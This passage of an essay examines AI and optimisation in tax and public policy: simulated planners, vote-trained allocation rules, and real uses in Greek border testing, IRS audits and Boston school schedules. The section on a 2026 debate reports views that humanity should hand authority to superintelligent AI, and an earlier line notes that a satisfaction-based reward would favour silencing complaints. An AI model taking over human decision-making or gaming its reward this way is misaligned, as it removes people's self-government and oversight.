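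It's uncertain how much a tax system could change people's preferences. Mökander and Schroeder rely mainly on national histories in which taxes and attitudes shaped each other over a long period, but these histories don't show that yearly adjustments would have a large effect. The danger would be greater if the reward counted public satisfaction, as one version of the LLM Economist's did. With real citizens, that reward would favour anything that made people stop complaining, whether or not their complaints were justified.

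### Which losses need a live experiment?

Zheng and colleagues kept the AI Economist inside a simulator, and that makes a large difference to these arguments:

| What is at risk | One schedule from a simulator, passed by a legislature | A system that learns from real taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Competing values | At risk, but legislators can amend or reject the schedule | At risk with every adjustment, with no vote |
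| Obligation | Mostly safe if the same published schedule applies to everyone | At risk, because people with equal incomes may pay different taxes |
| Self-determination | Mostly safe, because the planner can't practise changing real people's preferences | At risk if taxes can change what people want |

The AI Economist's simulated citizens have a fixed utility function, so training in that simulator can't favour a tax schedule for changing what people want. A schedule from a simulator could still change real people's preferences once it became law, as any tax can.

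As an intermediate option, a state could adopt a trained policy that has stopped learning. The state wouldn't experiment on anyone, but taxes would still change every year without a vote.

Two of the three losses are therefore mainly reasons to avoid live learning. Avoiding it may not make policy much worse, since Gasztowtt and colleagues found that a fixed table did just as well as an adjusting planner in the AI Economist's simulator. A real economy changes more than that simulator does, but a legislature can respond by commissioning a new table and voting on it.

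### Protection from other people's power

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that human discretion, which many people see as the humane alternative to automation, is itself a threat to freedom and equality. They start from Pettit's idea that a person is dominated, and so unfree, if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with her choices. A slave with a kind master is dominated even if the master never interferes. Laws limit this kind of power, but officials have to interpret them. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has power over everybody in the street, even if a democratic legislature wrote the law and people can complain afterwards. An automated system has no will or moods, so people don't have to flatter it to be treated well.

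One objection is that an automated system just passes on the will of the people who built it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even then, a general rule laid down in advance is better than an official's decision in each case, because people know what to expect and can plan their lives. They accept that, to be free of domination, a system must also be controlled by the people's representatives, let citizens contest its decisions, and rely only on reasons that everyone can accept. A bank's lending algorithm would fail to meet these conditions if customers had no say in it and could not contest its decisions.

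Their argument covers applying and enforcing laws, but not making them. It supports automatic tax assessment under a schedule that a legislature has passed. It gives much less support to Mökander and Schroeder's imagined system, because nobody can plan around rates that keep changing as the system learns. The argument does have some force against ordinary tax-making, though. American lawmakers sometimes create exemptions to please their supporters, and a planner has no supporters. The people who write its reward may have some, but a favour for one company is harder to hide in a general formula than in a thousand-page tax bill.

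When an official judges a citizen, the citizen can blame the official in return, and the official may feel it. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that this may be part of what makes the two equals, since in a caste system the lower castes aren't supposed to reproach the upper ones. People can criticise an automated decision, but it makes little sense to resent a machine, and its designers can say that they never foresaw the case. Sparks and Jayaram are uneasy about their own conclusion, though. Because society "isn't like a marriage", they aren't sure whether a democratic community needs anything more than criticism.

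### When every rule applies every time

Mökander and Schroeder agree that automation reduces arbitrary power, but add that patchy enforcement has always softened the effect of laws. Suppose the fine for a late tax return is $500 and officials impose it in one case out of five, so late filers pay $100 on average. If a computer fines all of them, the average rises to $500, although nobody has voted for a harsher law.

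A legislature could prevent this by cutting the fine to $100. But officials don't fine people at random. They may let off a man whose wife has just died, or a man who went to school with the inspector. Automation removes the mercy along with the favouritism, and lawmakers can restore the mercy only for situations they foresee.

Mökander and Schroeder suspect that if the state pursued all its laws and policies with perfect efficiency, people might find they were never comfortable with them. A supporter of automation could call that a benefit, because a rule that is tolerable only when officials ignore it should change. I think that's right in the long run, but until the rule changes, people are harmed by having to pay the full fine.

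### Should people choose the goals and leave the rest to AI?

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, defends letting AI make policy as well as apply it, and uses the AI Economist as an example. The defence has three premises. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics. The society should adopt the policies that do best by those values. In certain complex areas, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies. Sætra doesn't claim the last premise is true yet, but asks what would follow if it were.

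Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" that makes better policy than human experts, although nobody can work out how. One objection is that people need to take part in politics to flourish or to see their government as legitimate. Sætra replies that most people take little part in making policy now. With the box, everyone would equally lack influence over the details and have an equal chance to debate society's values. That debate might be easier to join than today's arguments about policy. Another objection is that nobody could understand the decisions. Sætra replies that politicians don't follow all of their economists' reasoning either, and that results matter more than understanding. A human council could supervise the system and answer for it, with a way to return to human decision-making if it failed.

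This is close to Mökander and Schroeder's point that optimisation requires goals to be stated openly. Few citizens understand the details of taxation, but everyone can discuss what taxes should achieve, such as equal incomes or equal opportunities. Politicians often avoid choosing between the two by promising "fairness" and letting each voter interpret the word. Publishing the reward function would make it harder to avoid the choice.

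Both arguments depend on separating a society's goals from the means of reaching them, which is difficult in tax policy. For example, citizens could all agree to maximise total utility and still be appalled when the system taxed tall people more. They would have to see the policy to learn that they also cared about the means. Sætra recognises that technical questions are also political, and makes the scheme conditional on humans keeping control of society's values. That control would have to extend quite far into the details of policy to catch a height tax.

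Sætra also deliberately leaves out the possible loss of freedom and autonomy, so the defence doesn't answer the argument that a system could shape the values it is supposed to serve. A later summary from the University of Oslo presents Sætra's conclusion as a challenge to democrats, who may need new and stronger arguments for human involvement in politics if it really matters.

### The threat of algocracy

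In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of governance. In his view, legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and this reliance makes both harder. He uses *algocracy* to mean a system of governance in which algorithms organise decisions and limit how people can take part.

Danaher's concern is that a system can be completely open and still be too complicated to follow. He gives the example of Amazon warehouses where software assigns each new item to wherever there is space, so unrelated products sit side by side. This saves space and time, and the workers know what the system is for, but they can't find anything without the software.

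Danaher and Sætra disagree most clearly about how much people need to understand. Danaher thinks a tax authority tells citizens too little if it says only that its algorithm picks out likely evaders, because a state that respects people as moral equals must let them examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions. By that standard, publishing a planner's reward isn't enough either, because people could know that the goal was lower inequality without anyone being able to explain why one bracket paid 43 per cent.

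Danaher accepts that algorithms could catch more tax evaders and might be less biased than officials, so he doesn't recommend giving them up. But he doubts that the obvious remedies would work. If humans review the algorithm, ordinary citizens will have to trust the few experts who understand it, and rule by experts has a similar problem. If people use their own AI assistants to explain the decisions, they may end up deferring to the assistants. He notes that when people and computers played chess as a team, top players could be a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often.

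*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. On that view, a rule that nobody fully understands might be acceptable if those rights were respected and those obligations met.

A legislature could also insist on a formula with visible weights, like the one in the COVID-19 simulation, even if it scored lower. Somebody wrote each clause of an existing tax code for a reason, and a journalist or an opposition politician can often find out what it was, even though the code as a whole is hard to understand. Nobody could do this for a bracket in the AI Economist's schedule.

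### Governing society or completing a task

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how much self-determination people should give up for better decisions. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason, much as Sætra does, that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

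Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. This would in effect be a tax and benefit system. He added that the basis for the distribution could come from human values, and said elsewhere that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

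Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, Newsweek, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security justifies giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions don't justify giving up self-government. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that his post didn't address his earlier remarks.

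Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" while changing little about what they build.

All three men therefore say that people should stay in control, but it is harder to say what that rules out. Amodei opposes AI governing society but often supports AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. Calculating one tax schedule for a legislature to debate is a task, while running Mökander and Schroeder's system is governing, even though each adjustment would look like a small task on its own. A state could move from one to the other without deciding to, if its legislature began by debating every new schedule and ended up approving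 them without debate because the last ten had worked.

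## Does it help to let people vote on the objective?

If choosing a reward is a political decision, an obvious remedy is to let the people affected make it. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used people's votes as the reward, so a planner learned the rule most likely to win an election. Another group, including two of the AI Economist's creators, has suggested that citizens vote on the reward formula before a planner maximises it.

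### Four players and a shared fund

The DeepMind experiment uses an online investment game that four people play for real money. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each depending on the version. Who gets the 10 is random. Each player privately chooses how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among the players.

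Three of the rules the researchers tested correspond to familiar political positions. A *strict egalitarian* rule divides the fund equally. A *libertarian* rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. A *liberal egalitarian* rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so someone who gives all 4 of their coins receives as much as someone who gives all 10 of theirs.

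Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins, and the rules divide it like this:

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under the strict egalitarian rule, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so they earn the most by keeping their coins and sharing in what others contribute. The libertarian rule removes that incentive but doesn't correct for the unequal start. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example would finish the round with 8.8 coins after contributing all 10, but with 10 after contributing none. In an experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under the strict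 egalitarian rule, and rich players didn't learn to contribute more under the liberal egalitarian rule.

### Training a rule to win votes

Koster and colleagues wanted a rule that people would prefer to all of these, without deciding in advance what makes a rule good. Training with live players would have cost too much and taken too long, so they used records from several thousand pilot participants to train *virtual players*, neural networks that imitate how people contribute.

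The virtual players also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of someone's vote was her relative payout, which is what she received from the fund divided by the coins she started with. The researchers therefore gave each virtual player this chance of voting for the learned rule over its rival:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.4 × D))

D is the player's relative payout under the learned rule minus her relative payout under the rival, added up over the ten rounds. If both rules treat her equally well, the chance is 50 per cent.

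An RL agent then played the planner in simulated games and learned to divide the fund in whatever way won the most votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. The researchers chose that rule as the opponent because it had won a tournament among virtual players.

This reward is better founded than most because it comes from how people actually voted, but it still gives some people's gains more weight than others'. One extra coin raises the chance of winning a player's vote from 50 to 67 per cent if the player started with 2 coins, but only from 50 to 53.5 per cent if the player started with 10. The training therefore favoured poorer players from the start.

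The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one because it pays people according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It compensates people for a poor start and punishes free riders, a combination that Koster and colleagues say draws on ideas from across the political spectrum. They gave the network no memory, so its decisions depend only on the current round, which makes the rule simple enough to put into words.

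### How people voted

New participants played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival. They knew the two only as referee A and referee B, and had to learn from experience how each one worked. They then voted for the referee they wanted in a final four rounds, again played for money. A lottery weighted by the votes chose the referee, so three votes out of four gave a referee a 75 per cent chance. Nobody could gain by voting insincerely, and a lone dissenter had a one-in-four chance of getting her way, whereas majority rule would have given her none.

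| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), gives 63.3 per cent for the last comparison and the same figures for the rest.

The liberal egalitarian rule was the hardest to beat. When players chose between it and the learned rule in the two most unequal versions of the game, the learned rule got 47.4 per cent of the votes, which Koster and colleagues treat as no reliable difference. The preprint reports the two versions separately. The learned rule got 51.8 per cent when the poorer players had 4 coins each. When they had 2, it got 43.5 per cent and lost by 210 votes to 162, although the virtual players had predicted a narrow win.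 The statistical test in the published paper checks only whether the learned rule was ahead, so it couldn't have detected a defeat.

The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They paid too little to poorer players who had given generously, and punished the rich player less than the learned rule did. The learned rule's win over them is an achievement, but they had practised on only a few simulated games, while the rule had gone through 10,000 rounds of training. The participants also didn't know which referee was human, and Koster and colleagues accept that they might have preferred the human if they had known.

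### What protected the minority

Koster and colleagues worry that their method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, the "tyranny of the majority". They think this risk is less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in most real economies.

The voting formula shows how bad the problem could get elsewhere. Suppose a rule raises three players' relative payouts by 1 each and lowers the fourth player's by 3. On average, it would get about 2.42 votes out of 4, compared with 2 for a rule that changes nothing. Lowering the fourth player's payout by 6 instead would reduce that average by less than 0.02 votes. The planner therefore gains almost nothing by limiting the harm to a player who is already almost certain to vote against the rule.

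In this game, the rich player had some protection for a different reason, which was that the other players needed their coins. When the rule trained on self-interested virtual players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, real rich players contributed less and less. That left everyone with less money, and the rule lost its election. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as people too ill to work, would not have this protection.

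The learned rule could also be harsh on such people. Someone who needed most of her coins for medicine would contribute less than half of them and get almost nothing back. No player in the game is like her, because every player can afford to give everything away.

The researchers suggest adding terms that protect minorities to the reward, much as laws do. Somebody would then have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly. That brings back part of the problem voting was supposed to solve, since one attraction of the method is that researchers don't have to choose the objective themselves.

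Koster and colleagues write that their results "do not imply support for a form of ‘AI government’". They see the method as a way to find promising rules, and elected representatives would then decide whether to use them.

### Later experiments with human players

The researchers in that experiment supplied both the voting formula and the opponent. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) uses neither. Instead, the learned rule competes against a copy of itself. Four people play two games under the same rule and vote for the one they preferred. The games differ only because people behave differently in each, so the votes show which kinds of game people like. A second network learns to predict votes from everything that happened in a game, and the planner adjusts the rule to make the kinds of game people prefer more common.

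The researchers repeated this seven times, with 1,656 participants, for about $40,000. New participants preferred the final rule to a strong rival. The method relies more on the participants and less on the designers than its predecessor, although the designers still chose the game and decided to give every vote equal weight.

Another experiment from the group used a fixed reward again, so we can compare what a formula measures with what people like. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to hand out money from a common pool. Four players could keep what they received or return some of it to the pool, where it grew by 40 per cent. The planner's reward was the total that players kept over the whole game.

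The planner learned to stop paying people who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then to tempt them back with a generous offer. With human players, the total was about 150 per cent higher than under the best of three simple rules. The money was also more evenly spread, with a Gini index of just over 0.2, compared with nearly 0.4 under that rule.

The trained policy was hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simpler rule that imitates it. Each round, the rule divides part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. The equal part is

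equal part = (size of the pool ÷ 200)^22

The pool can't exceed 200 units. When it is full, the rule divides all the money equally. At 190 units, it divides 32 per cent equally, and at 180 only 10 per cent. Players could check their own payments with a calculator.

The preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) compares this formula with a retrained planner, with 80 groups of four playing under each. The planner produced more money in total but spread it less equally. Players would clearly rather have played again under the formula, which they judged fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation.

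By this stage the researchers had begun explaining the simple rules to players, so it's hard to tell whether people liked the formula for its results or because they knew how it worked. Either way, the planner was less popular despite its higher score, and a legislature that compared only the scores would have picked it.

### Voting on the planner's goal

In the LLM Economist's elections, citizens chose who would set their taxes but not the objective. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose letting citizens vote on the objective instead. In their framework, Social Environment Design, citizens report their preferences, and a voting rule uses these to pick a social welfare function. The planner then sets taxes or other rules to maximise that function while the citizens work and trade. After a while the citizens vote again, and the next round starts where the last one ended.

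The voting rule picks from a list of objectives that someone has to write beforehand. The paper's examples are the sum of everyone's utilities, their geometric mean (a kind of average that drops sharply if anyone has very little), and the utility of the worst-off person. The paper also allows custom functions but doesn't say who could propose one. The planner's own preferences may also count in the vote, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, makes room for "moral objectivity", other biases, or an auctioneer who just wants revenue.

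The list of objectives and the planner's vote can each decide the result. In the earlier four-citizen country, rule A gave the citizens 10, 10, 10 and 10, rule B gave them 9, 12, 18 and 41, and rule C gave them 2, 4, 14 and 80. Suppose the list contains total income, the lowest income, and equality multiplied by total income, and everyone knows which tax rule each would produce. Equality multiplied by total income, which leads to rule B, beats either of the others head-to-head by three votes to one. If the author of the list leaves it out, two citizens vote for the lowest income because they do better under rule A, and two vote for total income because they do better under rule C. The planner's vote then breaks the tie.

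The paper illustrates the framework with a game in which citizens pick apples and a planner taxes them. The planner maximises

η × total apples + (1 − η) × apples of whoever has the fewest

where η (eta) is the average of the citizens' "selfishness", a number between 0 and 1 that the program gives each of them at random. Nobody actually casts a vote. The formula also treats selfishness as a wish for the largest total, which is odd. A selfish person who picks few apples would do better under a planner that helps the worst-off.

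The effects of such a formula are also hard to foresee. If the four citizens' average selfishness is 0.5, rule C scores 51, rule B 44.5 and rule A 25, so the planner chooses C, although three of the four citizens are better off under B. It chooses C whenever η is above about 0.26, because total income is a much larger number than the lowest income and so dominates the sum. Someone who voted for equal weights as a compromise, without working this out, would probably be dismayed by the resulting taxes.

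Zhang and colleagues present the framework as a research agenda and report no experimental results. They point out that the framework doesn't require majority voting, so a better voting rule might prevent a tyranny of the majority. They haven't found such a rule, and they list protecting minority views as an open problem. Arrow's theorem also limits what any voting rule based only on rankings can achieve.

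### Hanson's version

The framework borrows the idea of "voting on values" from the economist Robin Hanson, who first proposed in 2000 that societies combine it with betting on beliefs. In his scheme, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and people would bet in markets on whether a proposed policy would raise it. The government would adopt a policy if market prices clearly indicated that it would raise welfare.

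Hanson's scheme leaves more for people to do than Social Environment Design, where citizens choose from a list. Representatives could debate, bargain over and amend the measure. People would also write the policies, so a voter could read a proposal and see what bettors expected from it before it took effect. Bettors would have a reason to look for errors in a forecast, because they could make money from them. An RL planner finds its own rule, and the only forecast comes from its simulator.

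However, the bets are only about the official measure. If that measure were total income, an accurate market would approve rule C, just as the planner would.

### What voters still can't do

Voting improves on a reward that researchers choose alone. It adds evidence about what people want, and citizens who dislike the result may accept it more readily if they had a say. DeepMind's participants had also spent ten rounds under each rule before choosing between them, so they knew their options better than most voters know a party's tax plan.

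But those participants knew the results, though not the rule that produced them. Citizens voting on a welfare function would see the formula but might not know how it would affect them, and an informed choice requires knowing both the formula and its results. A simulator could help by showing voters how each formula would affect people like them, as long as its predictions were accurate.

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling DeepMind's method democratic. Sætra has also defended a technocracy of AI. They argue that besides finding the most popular policy, democracy involves leaders who make strategic decisions, organisations that speak for particular groups, and deliberation, in which people may change their minds after hearing each other's reasons. An algorithm that adds up preferences takes them as they are, without this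 deliberation.

DeepMind's researchers have since accepted much of this. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) write that training on votes offers "only a limited version of democracy", without deliberation, institutions or representative leadership. They hope that language models will one day help people reach agreement by talking as well as by voting.

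With discussion, a rich player in the investment game could have offered to contribute everything in return for a guaranteed refund, and a poorer one could have argued for lowering the threshold from about half to a third. Players could do neither because they could only choose between two finished referees. In a parliament, by contrast, a member who likes most of a bill can try to amend the rest.

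People may also prefer a result for themselves without wanting it as a rule for everybody. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) makes this point about AI systems trained on people's choices, because such training turns many individual preferences into a general rule. In the DeepMind elections, the strongest predictor of a vote was whether the player thought a referee would make her better off. That was a sensible way to choose her next game, but she might have answered differently if asked how a country should treat people with less money than her.

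Dai also distinguishes agreeing with a decision from agreeing to the process that produced it. Someone on the losing side of an election may still accept the result because she accepts majority voting. Dai draws on the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, for whom people must commit themselves to the collective decision rather than just supply the data for it. The crowdworkers whose games trained DeepMind's virtual players agreed to a paid experiment. If a state adopted the resulting rule, its citizens would have agreed to neither the rule nor the process that produced it.

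People who knew that the state was learning from them might also try to influence what it learned. Rich taxpayers, for example, could work less while the planner was training, to teach it to avoid high taxes on the rich.

Social Environment Design provides for regular votes, which would at least let people change their minds, but a new vote can't undo all the effects of an earlier one. In the apple game, if people pick every apple in an area, none ever grow back there. The planner is scored only on the current round, so it has no reason to save apples for the next one. Citizens who regretted voting for the largest harvest could choose a different formula, but they would have fewer apples left to share. The general framework limits how far the planner may change the rules in one round, which might slow this kind of damage, but the apple game omits that limit.

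## What happened when public bodies applied optimised rules to real people?

The tax and tariff planners described so far have set rules only for simulated citizens and for paid volunteers in short games. Much epidemic research is similar. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* describes a study in which an agent decides each week which schools to close in a simulated Great Britain. Aave's automated systems did change rules for real users, though they followed fixed formulas.

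Public bodies have used related methods on real people. In 2020 Greece let a reinforcement learning (RL) system choose which travellers to test for COVID-19. The US tax authority uses risk scores to help choose whom to audit, and it has worked with researchers who tested an RL method on its old records. In 2017 Boston computed new start times for its schools by ordinary optimisation, without learning. Only Boston's program produced a public rule, since the Greek and American systems picked individuals under rules that people had written.

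### Testing travellers in Greece

When Greece reopened its borders in the summer of 2020, it could test only about one in six arriving households for COVID-19. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues worked with the Greek government to build Eva, a system that chose which households to test. They describe it in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2021).

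Eva is a *multi-armed bandit*, a type of RL named after slot machines. A gambler facing a row of machines has to find out which one pays best while spending money on all of them. Eva faced the same problem with groups of travellers, and it learned from real test results, so it needed no simulated citizens. Its goal was to maximise

infections caught = sum of (tests given × share infected), over every day, point of entry and kind of traveller

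without using more tests than each point of entry had. The difficulty is that nobody knew the share infected. It averaged about 2 in 1,000, differed between groups and kept changing.

Travellers filled in a form at least a day before arriving. Eva grouped them by country and sometimes region, and estimated each group's infection rate from test results no more than 16 days old. It then assigned most tests to the groups that seemed riskiest and some to groups with little recent data. If it had tested only the riskiest groups, it would soon have had no recent data on the others and could have missed a sudden outbreak there. Selected travellers isolated for a day or two until their results came back, and Eva used those results to update its estimates.

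Eva chose which travellers to test at all 40 of Greece's points of entry from 6 August until about the end of October. In August and September it found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. The advantage fell to 1.36 times in October because there were fewer tourists and Greece could test a larger share of them. In the peak season, Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infected travellers as choosing whom to test based on their country's published cases, deaths or positive tests would have.

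Greece didn't run these alternatives, so the researchers had to estimate their results. Suppose Eva tests 400 of 1,000 travellers from one region and finds 8 infections, and tests 100 of 1,000 from another and finds 1. Dividing each count by the share tested gives about 20 infected travellers in the first group and 10 in the second. Random testing with the same 500 tests would reach a quarter of all 2,000 travellers and catch about 7.5 of the 30 infections, compared with Eva's 9. *Review and Commentary*, a 2021 University of Piraeus critique of an early version of the study, argues that flaws and biases in the method leave the claimed gains unproven. Eva plausibly outperformed random testing, since infection rates differed between groups, but the exact size of its advantage is less certain.

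Greece gave Eva full control over who got tested, but not over travel restrictions. The government could put a country on a "grey list", which required travellers from there to test negative before departure. This kept some infected people out, but also cut non-essential travel from the country by about 39 per cent. Eva suggested countries for the list, and the government's COVID-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office decided which to add.

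Bastani and colleagues explain that they could in theory have calculated the best cut-off for the list if they had known how many infected arrivals officials would accept in return for a given amount of tourism. Officials were reluctant to specify this because they wanted to keep some flexibility and consider other factors. Greece therefore automated the task that had one agreed goal and left the trade-off between goals to people.

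Eva's designers met officials twice a week. To protect privacy, they left out questions that might have been useful, such as the traveller's occupation, from the form. In a companion paper, *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, they say they chose methods that non-technical officials could follow. Each group of travellers had a single risk score that combined its estimated infection rate with the uncertainty about that estimate, so officials could see why some tests went to travellers who seemed safe. According to The Batch's *Who Needs a Covid Test?*, Greece stopped using Eva once vaccines and tests became widely available.

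### Choosing whom to audit

The US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 tax returns a year at random to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and many more because they look likely to be wrong. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) asked whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They tested bandit methods on records of random audits from 2006 to 2014, so the experiment caused no new audits. For each year, the program chose 600 returns out of more than 10,000, and its reward was the extra tax that the auditors had found.

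| Method | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

The greedy method always chooses the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. It finds the most money, but it rarely checks its predictions for other returns, so its estimate of total unpaid tax is badly off. Adaptive Bin Sampling, which the researchers invented, groups returns by predicted underpayment and draws more from the riskier groups. Each return's chance of selection is known, so the method can correct for the uneven sampling as the Greek researchers did.

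The researchers consider a biased estimate unacceptable for many public uses, and the IRS makes avoiding bias a priority. But if bias and spread are combined into a typical error, the greedy method is off by about 19 per cent and Adaptive Bin Sampling by about 25 per cent. A designer who rewarded accuracy in a typical year would therefore choose the greedy method. The reason to prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling is that its errors, unlike a bias, tend to cancel out over many years.

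Methods that found more money also tended to audit people with higher incomes, although income was not part of the reward. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the IRS was using the results of this and related research to improve its audit selection, which is well short of letting a bandit algorithm choose whom to audit.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how the IRS actually selected tax returns for audit. The IRS used several processes, including simple rules and risk scores, which the researchers don't describe as reinforcement learning. They examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods and gave their results as ranges. They found that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate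 of other taxpayers.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which can pay low-income workers even if they owe no tax. Within this group, Black claimants were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as non-Black claimants to face an audit. Computers do most of the selection and have no data on race, so the researchers think it unlikely that the IRS treated Black and non-Black people with identical returns differently.

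A large part of the explanation was that the IRS's main programme for auditing these claimants targeted wrongly claimed credits rather than unpaid tax in general. Suppose one claimant hides business income, which saves her $5,000 in tax and also gets her $2,000 of credit she isn't entitled to. Another claims $3,500 of credit for a child who doesn't meet the legal requirements. Ranking the cases by wrongly claimed credit puts the child claim first, while ranking them by all the missing money puts the hidden income first, by $7,000 to $3,500.

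Elzayn and colleagues simulated selecting claimants for audit using two different targets, neither of which was based on race. Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants when selection was by wrongly claimed credits, and fewer when it was by total underpayment. In the real data, returns from Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children, while the claimants who hid the most money were disproportionately non-Black people with business income.

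The narrower target is cheaper for the IRS to pursue, because it can check a claimed child by post, whereas auditing a business takes more work. The researchers found that aiming at total underpayment would uncover more unpaid tax but raise the cost of each audit. A tax authority can reasonably weigh that cost, but postal audits also burden the families who receive them. The IRS typically freezes their refund until the audit ends, and people on low incomes may struggle to find the documents it wants.

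### School start times in Boston

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) explains that many American school districts stagger their start times to save money, because one bus can then serve several schools in a morning. The three researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had won a competition to plan Boston's bus routes. In the summer of 2017, their routing program helped the city cut its bus fleet by 7 per cent, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*.

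The team then worked with the city on new start times. Their method, *local search*, begins with one schedule and keeps making changes that improve it. According to Ito in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, the new schedule was meant to let teenagers start later, because early starts may harm their health. It was also meant to get young children home before dark, give priority to pupils in special education, and correct existing start times that were unfair mostly to poorer families, without a larger budget. Until then, Boston had found no way to improve the times without tripling the cost.

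In December 2017, Boston's School Committee unanimously approved the first reform of school start times in 30 years. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reported that the computed schedule changed the times at 84 per cent of the city's 125 schools. Some primary schools would start at 7:15 a.m., and some schools would finish at 1:30 p.m. According to a complaint on the Boston Teachers Union website, start times for children as young as four could move by as much as two hours.

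Within days, a petition against the early starts had more than 5,300 signatures, according to *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse* (2017). At a packed meeting, one mother told the committee, "Your algorithm does not value our kids." Another parent, Sarena Nichol, said the new times would make it hard to find a job that fitted around collecting her child. On 22 December the city withdrew the schedule. The superintendent explained that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules" than officials intended, according to WHDH, a local television station.

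Ito, who ran MIT's Media Lab, had signed a newspaper article criticising the process. The modellers then asked to meet him and explained that they had surveyed and met parents. They knew that some families at every school would dislike any change, but they hadn't expected so much anger. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, although white families made up only about 15 per cent of the school population. Ito came to think that the schedule was better for most people, and that the families it helped had probably paid less attention. Bertsimas later told K-12 Dive, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture."

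The people in the photograph had the time and confidence to protest, but they weren't necessarily the ones who would have lost most. QUEST, a Boston parents' group, said in a statement that the plan would harm children and families of colour. Both accounts could be partly right, because a schedule can help poorer families on average and still cause some of them to lose a job.

The goals help explain the trouble. "More teenagers start after 8 a.m." measures the final start times, but not how much each family's schedule has to change. Ito notes that the team could have added constraints to prevent extreme cases such as the 1:30 finishes. For example, limiting any school's change to one hour would have protected parents like Nichol from the worst disruption, though it would probably have meant more buses or less sleep for teenagers. Boston learned how much people cared about disruption only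 after the schedule came out.

The withdrawal left the old, unequal start times in place. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* reports that the School Committee approved a policy listing measurable goals for any future schedule. The city also kept using the routing program, which saved money without changing school start times.

### Who could see the objective and stop the decision?

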